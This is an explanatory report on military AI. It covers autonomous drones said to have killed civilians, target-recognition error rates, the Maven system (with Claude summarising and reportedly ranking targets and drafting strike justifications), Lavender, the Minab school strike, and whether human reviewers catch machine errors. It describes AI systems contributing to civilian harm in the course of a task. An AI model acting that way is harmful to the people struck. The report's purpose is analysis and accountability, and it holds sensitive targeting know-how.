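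Even if the investigators are right, people made an important part of the decision. Operators sent the drone to that particular petrol station, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*. Its software was reportedly trained to recognise propane tanks and chose what to hit once it got there. The drone probably did not select the three people it killed, because it failed to steer around a nearby building and exploded before it reached its target. But the operators had already put civilians at risk by choosing a petrol station in a city.

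This makes the attack harder to classify. If the operators' target was the station, the software only picked the point to hit, and the weapon could count as semi-autonomous under the American definition. If the target was whichever propane tank the software found there, the weapon was autonomous. Either way, nobody could have called it off, because it had no radio.

The Insider reported that Bondar called the strike the first documented case of a Russian autonomous drone killing civilians. She had written in April that the V2U had already caused civilian casualties, so her later claim appears to depend on how well the Zaporizhzhia deaths are documented.

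### Claims about Ukrainian and American drones

A June 2026 report said that Ukrainian forces had tested ten drones near the town of Chasiv Yar in about mid-2024. The drones supposedly cut their communications link, then searched for Russian soldiers and killed them without human approval. The claim came from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, and Kyiv has not confirmed the test, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026). A developer may know about secret tests but also gains from making the technology sound advanced. Attacks like this can leave no video or operator's log, so others may be unable to check his account.

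There is better evidence that Ukraine is at least experimenting with AI that selects its own targets. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, said that Ukrainian forces were testing it in Russian-occupied Crimea. His statement carries more weight because Ukraine officially says it does not field such weapons. No deaths from these tests have been reported.

There is less evidence for the analysts' claim, reported by AFP, that the United States used autonomous weapons in Iran. According to Small Wars Journal, American forces used AI to help with targeting, while people made the final decision to attack. Just Security had found no reports that the United States had deployed fully autonomous offensive weapons, though it noted that the Pentagon had never directly denied doing so. The analysts may have been using "autonomous" more loosely.

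### Which limits survive a lost link

People can restrict a drone before they launch it, for example by limiting where and when it may attack and what type of target it may select. They can also keep the ability to approve or stop the attack by radio.

| Limit | What it depends on | If the link fails |
|---|---|---|
| Time | A clock on the drone | Still works |
| Area | The drone's estimate of its position | Still works, but navigation errors shift the boundary |
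| Target class | Recognition software | Still works, but misidentified objects get through |
| Abort signal | A radio link | Nobody can stop the attack |
| Required approval | A radio link | The drone cannot attack |

A time limit also restricts the area a drone can search. A drone that flies at 25 metres per second, with software that can recognise vehicles up to 1 kilometre away on either side, could search about 30 square kilometres in ten minutes and about 180 in an hour. A shorter limit leaves less time for a school bus or an ambulance to enter an area that the commander believed was clear of civilians.

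Limiting a drone to one class of target protects civilians less when the class is broad. A drone limited to tanks should ignore almost everything that civilians own, but one limited to vehicles could attack civilian cars and buses. Even a drone that recognises every tank correctly could attack one whose crew was trying to surrender, unless its software could also recognise surrender.

Jamming has opposite effects on the drones in the last two rows of the table. It removes the human veto over a drone that attacks unless someone stops it, but it stops the attack if the drone needs approval. Similarly, if the operator does nothing, Patriot fires in automatic mode but not in semi-automatic mode.

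Designers can also program what a drone does if it loses contact with its operator. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Future Force* notes that many remotely controlled aircraft make an emergency landing or return to base. An attack drone could do the same, but an enemy could then defeat it by jamming, which terminal guidance is meant to prevent. As a compromise, designers could let the drone finish an attack on a target that a person had already marked, but not select a new one. This would keep much of the benefit of terminal guidance, although nobody could call off the attack if a civilian approached.

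### Many drones under one operator

One reason to automate drones is to reduce the number of people needed to operate them. *Defining Autonomy* says that a single FPV attack typically takes three to six people, including a pilot, someone to watch the sensors, an engineer and a commander. At that rate, ten simultaneous attacks would take 30 to 60 people.

Manufacturers promise to reduce this number. Anduril advertises teams of drones "under the command of a single human operator". The Russian company Kronshtadt said in 2021 its planned Grom aircraft would manage up to ten smaller drones and reassign their tasks in flight. Two years later it announced a partnership with another manufacturer to develop software for controlling swarms. Bondar found no verifiable evidence that Kronshtadt's system had reached the battlefield, and the Ukrainian soldiers she asked could not confirm its use.

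Drones attacking together are a swarm only if they share information and divide the work between them, and AI largely handles this coordination, according to the Institute for the Study of War (2025). In December 2024, Ukraine attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry, but people controlled the machines remotely. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators selected the final targets on their screens, although Just Security says the drones could continue if they lost the signal.

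The V2U is the best candidate for a swarm in combat. Groups of six or seven have flown in formation with differently coloured markings on their wings. Bondar suggests that each drone's camera may recognise the others by these markings, which would let the group coordinate without radio, though she acknowledges that this is an inference. When air defences shoot one down, she says, the others take evasive action and then regroup. Drones with the same route and software might also stay together and turn at similar moments without dividing targets among themselves. To settle whether the V2U swarms, investigators would need to find code that assigns different tasks to different drones.

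One operator could launch ten drones, but would then have to check all their targets, like an officer approving shots at many missiles. If each drone found a possible target within the same minute, the operator would have six seconds to check each one. Unlike incoming missiles, the drones could circle while they waited, but they might run out of power or be shot down.

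## How often target recognition is wrong, and why

An operator with six seconds to check a target relies heavily on the software that found it. How often that software is right depends partly on where people use it. The same program can be right almost every time when it identifies missiles over the open sea but wrong two times out of three in a town, because most objects in a town are not targets.

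### How software labels a picture

A computer stores a picture as a grid of numbers that give the brightness and colour of each pixel. A detector, usually a neural network, uses those numbers to find and label objects. Its first layers respond to simple patterns such as edges, and later layers combine these into larger shapes such as wheels or a gun turret. The network then produces many candidate boxes around possible objects, each with a score for every label it has learned, such as 0.83 for "tank" and 0.11 for "truck". The software merges boxes that cover the same object and discards any that score below a threshold.

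Engineers train the network on pictures in which people have drawn boxes around objects and labelled them. An algorithm adjusts the network until its output is close to the human labels. The network learns whatever features distinguish one label from another in those pictures, which may not be the features a person would look for. If most of the tanks in the pictures stood on mud, the network may rely partly on the mud to identify a tank.

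A detector's high score for a label doesn't necessarily mean the label is likely to be right. In *AegisBench*, Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026) trained three detectors to find people in drone photographs, as a search-and-rescue team might, and chose the best score threshold for each. On one set of photographs, the best threshold was 0.99 for one detector and 0.45 for another. An operator who sees "0.9" beside a box therefore can't tell how likely the label is to be right without knowing how that detector's scores relate to its accuracy.

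### Where to set the threshold

Recall is the share of real targets that the software finds. Precision is the share of the objects it labels as targets that really are targets. Suppose a drone flies over a town and its camera picks up 1,000 objects, of which 10 are military vehicles. The software finds 95% of the military vehicles and wrongly flags 2% of everything else:

- true targets: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5
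- false targets: 990 × 0.02 = 19.8
- precision: 9.5 ÷ (9.5 + 19.8) = 32%

About two of every three objects that the software reports are something else, even though it correctly ignores 98% of the ordinary objects.

Now suppose a ship faces a mass attack in which 990 of the 1,000 objects are hostile missiles and 10 are friendly aircraft. The same software would report about 940 true targets and 0.2 false ones, a precision of 99.98%.

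Raising the threshold removes false targets but also loses real ones. The table uses invented rates to show what happens to both mixes.

| Threshold | Targets found | Other objects flagged | Town (10 targets in 1,000) | Missile attack (990 targets in 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% | 10% | 9.9 true, 99 false | 10 missed, 1 false |
| Medium | 95% | 2% | 9.5 true, 19.8 false | 50 missed, 0.2 false |
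| High | 80% | 0.2% | 8 true, 2 false | 198 missed, 0.02 false |

A commander in the town would probably choose the high threshold, because a drone can look for a missed vehicle again tomorrow. The ship's captain would choose the low one, because one missed missile could sink the ship.

Vinaykumar and Kamasani set their thresholds by maximising a standard measure called F1, which gives precision and recall equal weight:

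F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Different people can die when a weapon fails to recognise a real target than when it identifies a false one, so it is hard to justify giving the two errors equal weight. Someone has to decide how many false targets to accept for each real one, and an engineer may make that decision long before the weapon reaches a battlefield.

### Open sea and town

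The 2% false-alarm rate can vary from place to place. It may be higher in a town, because many trucks, buses and construction machines there share some features with military vehicles. The software would also have many more ordinary objects to examine in a town than at sea. To reach 95% precision in the town without missing more targets, it could flag only about one ordinary object in 2,000.

This helps explain why armies have been able to use some autonomous weapons for years. According to the ICRC, they typically use these weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians.

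Each of the ten friendly aircraft near the ship still has a 2% chance of being labelled hostile, the same as an ordinary object in the town, so high precision does not make them any safer.

Checking the same object repeatedly may help less than one would expect, because a tractor that looks like a howitzer in one picture will probably look like one in the next, taken from almost the same place. The detector in *Multispectral-Polarization-Infrared Multi-Aperture Camouflaged Vehicle Detection* (2026) needs only 16 milliseconds per picture on a small onboard computer, so a drone could check an object about 60 times a second. Requiring two detections in a row would cut a 2% false-alarm rate to 0.04%, but only if the mistakes were independent.

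### What tests have found

Researchers often summarise a detector's performance as mean average precision (mAP). They vary the threshold, measure precision at each level of recall, and average the results over all the labels. A perfect detector scores 100, but a score of 50 does not mean half the labels are right. A detector can find an object and still lose points for drawing the box badly.

*Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested freely available detectors on new military footage from France and Norway. On drone images, the best detector scored about 27 out of 100 on a lenient version of average precision, which accepts loosely drawn boxes. On a stricter version, none scored above 10 for small objects seen from the air. The detectors only had to find people and vehicles, and buses and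 tanks counted as the same kind of object.

None of the detectors was trained on military images, so an army's own software should do better. The scores also understate how many vehicles the detectors found, because some of the boxes they drew around tanks left out the gun barrel. That lowered the score even though the rest of the tank was inside the box.

Other experiments tested detectors on familiar pictures and then on unfamiliar ones. Stein, Eker and colleagues at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, trained a detector to tell 15 types of military vehicle apart and then tested it on camouflaged ones (*Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, 2026). Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues, also at TNO, trained a detector on infrared pictures, mostly from drones flying at 80 to 120 metres. They then tested it on one new collection with similar views and another from drones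 at 5 to 20 metres (*RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains*, 2026). Vinaykumar and Kamasani darkened their test photographs to imitate dusk, and tested one detector on real night pictures as well.

| Task | Familiar pictures | Changed conditions | After more training | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling military vehicles apart | 86.6 mAP | 56.8 mAP (camouflage) | 69.9 mAP | Stein and colleagues |
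| Finding vehicles in infrared | 63.3 mAP | 50.8 mAP (similar views) | 67.5 mAP | Eker and colleagues |
| Finding vehicles in infrared | 63.3 mAP | 25.6 mAP (much lower flight) | 52.3 mAP | Eker and colleagues |
| Finding people | 89% found | 0% found (simulated dusk) | 19% found | Vinaykumar and Kamasani |
| Finding people | 89% found | 0.3% found (real night) | 0.5% found | Vinaykumar and Kamasani |

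The camouflage test used close-up photographs taken from the ground, in which the vehicles were still easy to see. The detector's main difficulty was telling similar types of vehicle apart. A drone a kilometre away would capture each vehicle in far fewer pixels, so it would probably score lower.

Military software has also failed when the viewing angle changed. Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described an experimental program that had learned to recognise a surface-to-air missile from an oblique angle but failed when asked to find several missiles from almost directly overhead, according to HotHardware's *US Air Force Finds AI Brittle And Not Great At Tactical Targeting*. Weather, lighting and terrain were already causing problems for automatic target recognition in the 1980s and 1990s, according to the Special Competitive Studies Project's *Sensing the Threat 2026* (2026).

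The results for darkness are the most extreme and need the most caution. At the darkest simulated level, with about 1/22 of the original light, all three detectors found nobody. In the real night pictures, which showed city streets, one of them found 2 of 759 people. That detector was trained on pictures of staged rescues, so the change of scene explains some of the failure. The paper is a preprint by high-school students, but they published their code and results so that others can repeat the tests.

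Bad conditions can also produce false targets. Simulated glare from water raised one detector's false alarms from 33 to 655 and cut its precision from 97% to 51%. In dense fog, a high-flying drone's software can confuse blurred objects with the background, according to *Teaching in adverse scenes* (2025).

An operator may notice a false alarm because the software marks it with a box on the screen, which the operator can check. When the software misses someone, the screen looks the same as it would over empty ground. A drone programmed to break off its attack when it detects people near the target will continue the attack if its software fails to detect them in the dark.

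### What more training data can fix

When Eker and colleagues added local pictures to the detector's training, using real infrared images from the same collection, it scored higher on the similar views than it originally had on familiar ones. The original drop was therefore mostly due to unfamiliarity. The low-flying drone pictures remained harder even with local training, perhaps because there were only about 1,000 of them.

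An army may not have such pictures before it enters a new area. Most vehicle data sets come from satellites or ground cameras, whose views differ greatly from a drone's, according to *A Review of Vision-Based Vehicle Detection for UAV-Based Traffic Monitoring* (2026). In air defence, well-known data sets for spotting drones from the ground contain only clear weather, according to *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026). A good score on them is therefore weak evidence of how well a system detects drones in fog.

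Engineers can sometimes generate the pictures they lack. Stein and colleagues recovered almost half of the lost score by using an image generator to add camouflage to photographs of uncamouflaged vehicles. For fog, training on bad-weather pictures has generally worked better than cleaning up each picture before detection, according to research cited in *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog* (2026).

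But artificial pictures can also make a detector worse. One generator that Eker and colleagues tried moved some of the vehicles while converting colour photographs to infrared, so the labels marked the wrong places and the detector scored lower than it had without the extra pictures. In Vinaykumar and Kamasani's experiment, training on darkened photographs helped with simulated dusk, but at night the detector still found only 4 of the 759 people.

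More training data cannot restore information that the camera never recorded. If a vehicle covers only a few pixels, or the picture is almost black, the drone has to fly closer or carry another sensor. An infrared camera can work in the dark, but its software also needs training for the places where the drone will fly.

### How people compare

People make recognition errors too. In 1994, American pilots mistook two Black Hawks for Russian helicopters. But few experiments test people and software on the same pictures. In an article about the US military exercise Scarlet Dragon, Air & Space Forces Magazine reports a test in which AI alone had a precision of 44%, compared with about 85% for people alone. When the AI showed people where to look, precision exceeded 95%.

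The test supports using software to search and people to check, but the published figures don't show how many targets the software and the people each missed, or how long the people had. Precision also depends on the mix of objects, so the AI's 44% precision in this test could be much higher or lower elsewhere.

The night pictures allow another, rougher comparison. Human annotators could evidently see the 759 people, since they had marked them. But annotators can enlarge a picture and take their time, unlike an operator with six seconds.

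### What a picture leaves out

The law of war requires attackers to distinguish fighters and military objects from civilians and civilian objects. Many of the differences are invisible from the air, so even a perfect detector would meet only part of this requirement.

| What the camera shows | What it may leave open |
|---|---|
| A truck | Whether it carries ammunition or flour |
| A person with a rifle | Whether they are a soldier, a police officer or a farmer guarding livestock |
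| A soldier lying still | Whether they are taking cover or badly wounded |
| A school with vans outside | Whether troops have moved in |

Some objects, such as tanks and warships, are military by nature, so an attacker can judge them mostly by their appearance. Others become military through their use, such as a barn where an army stores shells. The ICRC argues that a generalised target profile suits this second group badly, because their status depends on context. A van that was carrying soldiers when the commander launched the drone may be carrying a family by the time the drone arrives.

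A person's status can change even faster. Civilians lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in hostilities, which *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (2026) defines as an individual's specific involvement in acts of hostility. A farmer may therefore be a lawful target while shooting at soldiers and a protected civilian an hour later, still carrying the same rifle. Soldiers gain protection if they are captured, defenceless because of wounds or sickness, or clearly trying to surrender, according to *Targeting people* (2019), a policy note by the British non-profit Article 36.

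Software can recognise some signs that people or objects are protected from attack. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) shows a standard detector finding the red crosses on a mobile military hospital's tents and trucks. It says such tasks, including recognising basic signs of surrender, range "from easy to difficult, but not impossible". A weapon that held fire when it detected a red cross could prevent some terrible mistakes.

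But most protected people carry no emblem (*A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem*, 2023), so the software would have to recognise that they are wounded, unarmed or surrendering. Its recall, the share of these people it recognises, would then matter more than its precision. If it recognised 95% of surrenders, the weapon could still attack one in every 20 people who tried to surrender.

SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, warns that bias can lead military AI to misidentify some groups of people or fail to detect them. For example, if the fighters in the training pictures mostly wear the same clothes as local farmers, the software may learn to flag farmers. More varied pictures would reduce that error, but SIPRI says nobody can remove bias entirely.

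Training pictures also need labels. An annotator can label a man and his rifle, but usually can't tell from the picture whether the man is a fighter. If the annotator guesses, the software will learn to reproduce the guess, and adding more pictures labelled the same way would not correct it. Longer observation might help, for instance if a drone saw the man load shells into a mortar. A report from someone on the ground who knows who he is could also help.

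## AI systems that propose targets for people to approve

Before a strike, military planners can draw on old satellite pictures, intercepted calls and reports from people on the ground, as well as a drone's camera. A decision-support system is software that combines such sources and proposes targets or actions, which a person then approves or rejects. The target can be a building or a person, and the proposal may come minutes or weeks before the attack.

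### From data to strike

Suppose an army wants to find the warehouses that supply an enemy's missile launchers. It starts with its existing records. The U.S. Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), for example, maintains a database of thousands of potential targets, according to The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026). Each target has a number and an agency responsible for keeping its entry up to date. Analysts and software can compare these entries with new satellite pictures, radar signals and intercepted messages.

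Image-recognition software can pick out trucks or launchers in pictures. Other programs can score places or people by how closely they resemble known targets. A warehouse might score highly because trucks visit it at night and a phone linked to a missile unit often appears there. A bakery that delivers bread to the unit could score highly for the same reasons.

Once an analyst or the software proposes the warehouse as a target, it is given coordinates and a priority. Intelligence staff can then check that the information about it is correct and recent. Lawyers consider whether an attack would be lawful, and civilian-harm specialists map who lives and works nearby and look for ways to attack that are less dangerous for them. In the United States, a three-star commander usually gives approval, or someone more senior does if the target is sensitive. A crew then fires at the coordinates, and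 analysts study new pictures to see what it hit.

A mistake in the first step can pass through all the others. If the database wrongly lists the bakery as a depot, the software can calculate its position correctly, a planner can choose a suitable missile, and the missile can accurately hit the bakery.

### Maven and Claude

The Maven Smart System, made by the American data company Palantir, combines most of these steps in one program. It draws on more than 150 data inputs, according to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that Maven merged radar signals, satellite and drone pictures and electronic communications into a "common operating picture" of the battlefield. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that Maven also identified which friendly unit was best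 placed to strike each target and suggested how to attack it.

People familiar with Maven's use told The Washington Post that it suggested targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance while the United States was planning its attack on Iran. The Decoder, citing the Guardian, reports that Maven also recommends weapons based on stocks and past performance, and uses automated reasoning to assess the legal grounds for a strike. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that officers can plan a strike by clicking and dragging, which cuts the work from hours or days to minutes.

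Maven also uses a language model, a type of AI that reads and writes text. During the Iran war this was Anthropic's Claude, which the Pentagon was already replacing after a dispute with the company. According to Albergotti, Claude scanned documents and summarised the relevant ones. An officer with 50 reports about a site could then read one page instead. But if only one report mentioned children and the summary left that out, the officer would not know about them.

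Accounts differ on whether Claude did more than this. Air Force Times reports that Claude ranked targets by strategic importance and drafted a legal justification for each strike, while The New York Times (2026) says it does not directly create targets. Both could be true, since ranking a list is different from adding to it. The ranking still matters a great deal when there is only time to attack the targets at the top. A lawyer who receives a drafted justification for a strike still has to look for the arguments against it.

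### Gospel and Lavender

In Gaza, the Israeli military has used Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), which mainly proposes buildings, and Lavender, which marks people. The Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published the best-known account of Lavender in +972 Magazine and Local Call in April 2024, relying on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. According to that account, the software marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants and was wrong in about 10% of cases, and officers approved its proposals after about 20 seconds.

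The Israeli military acknowledged that Lavender existed but called it "a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources", according to The Cove. It said its systems help human analysts rather than replace them, and called the published figures "baseless in fact".

The description of Lavender as a database contradicts the officers less than it seems to, because a database that cross-references sources can still produce a list of people to attack. The disagreement over the figures is more serious. The figures come from the six officers, who may have seen the system at first hand, but outsiders can't test their accounts, and practice may have varied between units. The military's denial is also hard to test. The Cove points out that even if the Israeli checks were adequate, the military has not documented them well enough for an independent review.

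If the officers are right, the reviews did very little to slow the approval of targets. At 20 seconds each, one officer could review all 37,000 people in about 206 hours, or 21 ten-hour days. If 10% of the whole list was wrong, 3,700 people should not have been on it.

A 10% error rate would also be hard to achieve. Suppose a territory has a million adults, of whom 30,000 are fighters, and the software correctly lists 90% of the fighters, or 27,000 people. To keep errors to 10% of the list, it could wrongly flag at most 3,000 of the 970,000 other adults, or about one in 320. Anyone checking this rate would also need another way to identify fighters, and the intelligence they used might contain the same mistakes as the intelligence used to make the list.

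### A thousand targets in a day

Jean-Marc Rickli's figure of as many as 1,000 targets a day for American forces in Iran matches the start of the war, but the daily average was lower. American forces struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to The News' *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026). By 11 March, the twelfth day, they had hit 5,500, or about 460 a day. The White House later counted more than 13,000 in 38 days, or about 340 a day.

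If 20 teams split 1,000 targets a day and each team worked ten hours, they would have 12 minutes to review each target. A single commander who had to approve all 1,000 in the same ten hours would have 36 seconds for each.

| Targets per day | Time per target for 20 teams | Time per target for one commander |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12 minutes | 36 seconds |
| 460 | 26 minutes | 78 seconds |
| 340 | 35 minutes | 106 seconds |

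The number of teams is invented, and several commanders probably shared the approvals. Planners can also review fixed targets before a war starts. The Israeli military has said that it and the United States spent "thousands of hours" identifying sites in Iran.

But much of the American review seems to have happened late. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* cites officials who told Bloomberg that staff had to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets within days after negotiations with Iran collapsed. Staff had needed hours to prepare target lists in earlier conflicts. With Maven, they did much of the work in minutes, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*.

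In 12 minutes, a team could compare a new satellite picture with an old one and search for the site online, but it could not watch the site for a day to see who goes in. If software saves two hours of work on each target, commanders can use that time for more careful checks or for more targets. At the start of the Iran war, they seem to have used much of the time saved to attack faster.

### The school in Minab

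On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to The Free Press Journal. Iranian state media put the total at 182.

A preliminary U.S. military investigation found that the strike was an American mistake. According to The New York Times, officers at CENTCOM created the coordinates from outdated DIA data while planning attacks on the naval base next door. Just Security reports that munitions experts also identified fragments of a Tomahawk cruise missile, which no other country in the war is known to operate.

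The school building had once been part of the base, but a wall had separated them since 2015. By early 2016 the school had its own entrance, and by 2017 Google Earth showed a play area. An American analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool. The tool wasn't connected to the official targeting database, so the remark never reached commanders, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026). Staff reviewed the building several more times without correcting its entry. The database dates from the 1980s and often relies on people to enter updates by hand. Its more automated replacement is years behind schedule.

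In the Minab school strike, people apparently trusted the software too little. The Pentagon's target-development platform had alerts that told users to verify old intelligence again, but senior commanders bypassed them for "expediency", sources told CNN. The alerts had appeared repeatedly, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

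Civilian-harm specialists might also have noticed the school. But the Pentagon had cut CENTCOM's team from ten people to one, and nobody on the team looked at the site before the strike, officials told Bloomberg.

Analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders still reviewed the target, and were reportedly confident that it was military. Suppose each of four reviewers misses one in five wrong targets. If they check independently, all four will miss only one wrong target in 625. But if all four rely on the same database entry, the later reviewers will probably repeat the first one's mistake, and almost one in five wrong targets could get through.

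### Whether AI played a part

In March 2026, former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign told Albergotti that human analysts were to blame for Minab, not AI. They said that the naval base had probably been on American target lists for years, and that the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets. A former senior defence official also told The Washington Post he would be surprised if the site was not already on a list.

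Bloomberg's September investigation, which drew on more than two dozen current and former officials, attributed a larger role to AI. Officials said some CENTCOM staff had relied too heavily on Maven because they expected it to detect outdated or inconsistent intelligence. According to The Free Press Journal, Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the data or for finding flaws in it, and that nothing showed its software was to blame.

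These accounts are compatible. People left the wrong label in the database, and others may have checked it less carefully because they thought Maven would check it. In that case, Maven could have contributed to the deaths without making an error.

The evidence that Maven itself proposed the school is weaker. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) says Bloomberg reported that it did, but other summaries of Bloomberg's investigation say only that Maven helped process and prioritise a site already labelled as military. David Petraeus, a retired American general, said he believed a person made the final decision, but nobody has publicly identified that person.

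The Pentagon's findings could resolve much of this. The officer who led the inquiry submitted a report in April, but the Pentagon had still not published it by late October. Maven's records might show whether the system suggested the site, what warnings appeared and how long each reviewer looked at it.

The legal question depends less on the software, because attackers must take all feasible precautions to verify a target whether or not they use AI. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* argues that a gross failure to do so can be evidence of the recklessness needed to prove a war crime. In September a UN-backed fact-finding mission said there were "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed war crimes in two strikes, including the one in Minab, according to Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible U.S.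 war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026). The White House rejected the report.

### The case for using the software

Supporters of these systems can cite Minab as a reason to use more AI. A computer could have compared satellite pictures from different years or searched the internet, where even a list of Iranian businesses included the school. People cannot check every site this way by hand. When relations with North Korea worsened in 2017, American intelligence staff began updating several thousand outdated targets there, and the most important updates took more than a year.

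After Minab, Palantir added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and looks for reasons to reject it. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that it has already found some anomalies, but gave no figures for how many bad targets it catches or how often it raises a false alarm. If it flagged half of all targets, hurried staff might start ignoring it, as commanders reportedly ignored the warnings about old intelligence.

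The published evidence on accuracy is mixed. Air Force Times cites 2024 Pentagon data in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad conditions, Maven's accuracy fell below 30%. The software has probably improved since then. In the Scarlet Dragon test described earlier, people working with AI were more precise than people or AI alone.

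Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands CENTCOM, said AI tools "help us sift through vast amounts of data in seconds" and that people always make the final decisions on what to shoot. His account supports the claim that these tools are fast, but commanders have published little evidence on whether faster sifting reduces the number of wrong targets.

Defenders also argue that software reduces mistakes caused by fatigue. It can apply the same test to every target, while an analyst at the end of a double shift may skip a step. But software can also repeat the same mistake across many targets. To test the claim, an army would have to compare the errors that tired analysts make with and without the software, and the public accounts of Maven in Iran include no such comparison.

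Another argument is that software can keep better records than people. It can log what each reviewer saw, how long they looked and who approved the strike. The Cove proposes that after each strike based on an AI recommendation, Australian units record which model they used, its confidence level and what they did to verify the target. Investigators could then find patterns, such as one data source often being out of date.

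Such records are useful only if someone independent can read them. Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that after the Minab strike, CENTCOM let only a handful of officers see what investigators had learned from interviews. His sources said this kept the lessons from commanders who were still launching strikes. They also said the Pentagon had not ordered the full intelligence review that normally follows a major strike, although a U.S. official said the separate inquiry was meant to replace it.

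### Why the definitions leave these systems out

The Tomahawks that hit the school flew to coordinates that people had approved. The attack was not autonomous under the American definition, because no weapon selected the target. That would be true even if Maven had proposed the school. The attack was not autonomous under the ICRC's definition either, because a person chose the particular building.

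Both definitions depend on what a weapon does after a person activates it. A decision-support system usually proposes targets before that point, and it need not be connected to a weapon. The definitions therefore count a ship's gun that fires at missiles as autonomous, but not software that marks thousands of people for attack.

There are reasons to keep decision-support systems separate from autonomous weapons. A person can still reject a proposed target, and a definition that covered everything that influences a decision to attack might include maps and spreadsheets. But the narrower definition leaves decision-support systems out of the UN talks, which Rickli criticises. The weapons under discussion in Geneva are not yet widely used, while Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde told AFP, in an interview carried by Gulf News, that some targeting and decision-support systems are "already widely deployed".

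How much a target-proposing system decides depends on what people do with its proposals. Suppose software examines 100,000 buildings and proposes 100 as targets, and an officer rejects five. The officer made the final decision in all 100 cases, but the software ruled out the other 99,900 buildings and largely determined which 95 were attacked. If ten of the proposals were wrong, the officer approved at least five of them.

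The officer's rejection rate alone can't show whether the review works. A 5% rejection rate could mean that the software is very good or that the officer hardly looks at the proposals. During an exercise, an army could test the review by secretly adding known civilian sites to the proposals and counting how many the officer rejects.

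## Whether a human supervisor catches the machine's errors

How many mistaken proposals get past a reviewer depends on how often the machine is wrong and what share of its errors the reviewer catches:

wrong approvals = proposals × error rate × (1 − catch rate)

Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets and 50 of them (5%) are wrong. A reviewer who catches 60% of the errors rejects 30 wrong targets and approves the other 20 (2% of all proposals). Engineers can estimate the software's error rate by testing it, but the reviewer's catch rate is harder to estimate because it changes with working conditions.

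### What a reviewer needs

To catch the machine's errors, a reviewer needs time to check its proposals, information from another source, the skill to interpret that information and the authority to refuse.

When proposals arrive faster than staff can check them, staff only glance at some of them. In an invented example, a careful check might catch 60% of errors and a glance 10%.

| Careful checks | Glances | Errors caught | Wrong approvals |
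|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 30 | 20 |
| 600 | 400 | 20 | 30 |
| 200 | 800 | 10 | 40 |
| 0 | 1,000 | 5 | 45 |

In the last row, a person approves every target, but the result is almost the same as with no review. The 20-second reviews reported for Lavender would probably count as glances. However, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) says the early reports that officers had only seconds to decide were likely incorrect.

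Extra time does not help if the reviewer sees only the machine's own data. Suppose 30 of the 50 errors come from an outdated database, and the reviewer checks each proposal against the same database. Those 30 will all look correct. If the reviewer still catches 60% of the other 20 errors, 38 wrong targets get through, and the overall catch rate falls from 60% to 24%.

A reviewer's skill includes knowing how the system reaches its conclusions and when it tends to fail. Authority means that a reviewer who has doubts can stop the attack. For about 20 years, American rules required "positive human control" over automated air defences without defining it. According to Hawley, the engineering psychologist who studied Patriot, developers and users claimed to meet this requirement even when the human control was little more than "a warm body at the system's control station".

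Improving the machine can also make the reviewer less careful. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier experiments which found that people made more errors of this kind when the automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. If better software cut the error rate from 5% to 2%, but the reviewer's catch rate fell from 60% to 20%, the software would make 30 fewer errors per 1,000 outputs, but wrong approvals would fall only from 20 to 16.

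### Watching a Patriot screen

After Patriot's two friendly-fire shootings in 2003, Major General Michael Vane asked the Army Research Laboratory how to keep crews alert. He described their work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

Hawley, who worked on the laboratory's reply, explains why that minute is so difficult. Automation turns an operator who used to control each step into someone who watches the system do it. The operator has less to do but more indicators to monitor. Hours pass without an attack, and the system is usually right, so checking it starts to seem pointless. When a strange track appears, the operator has to work out what is happening in the sky before judging whether the software is wrong, and by then the missile may have left its launcher.

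Operators who rarely control an engagement themselves also get worse at it over months. Simulators can give them practice, but extreme situations, where a person most needs to step in, are hard to train for.

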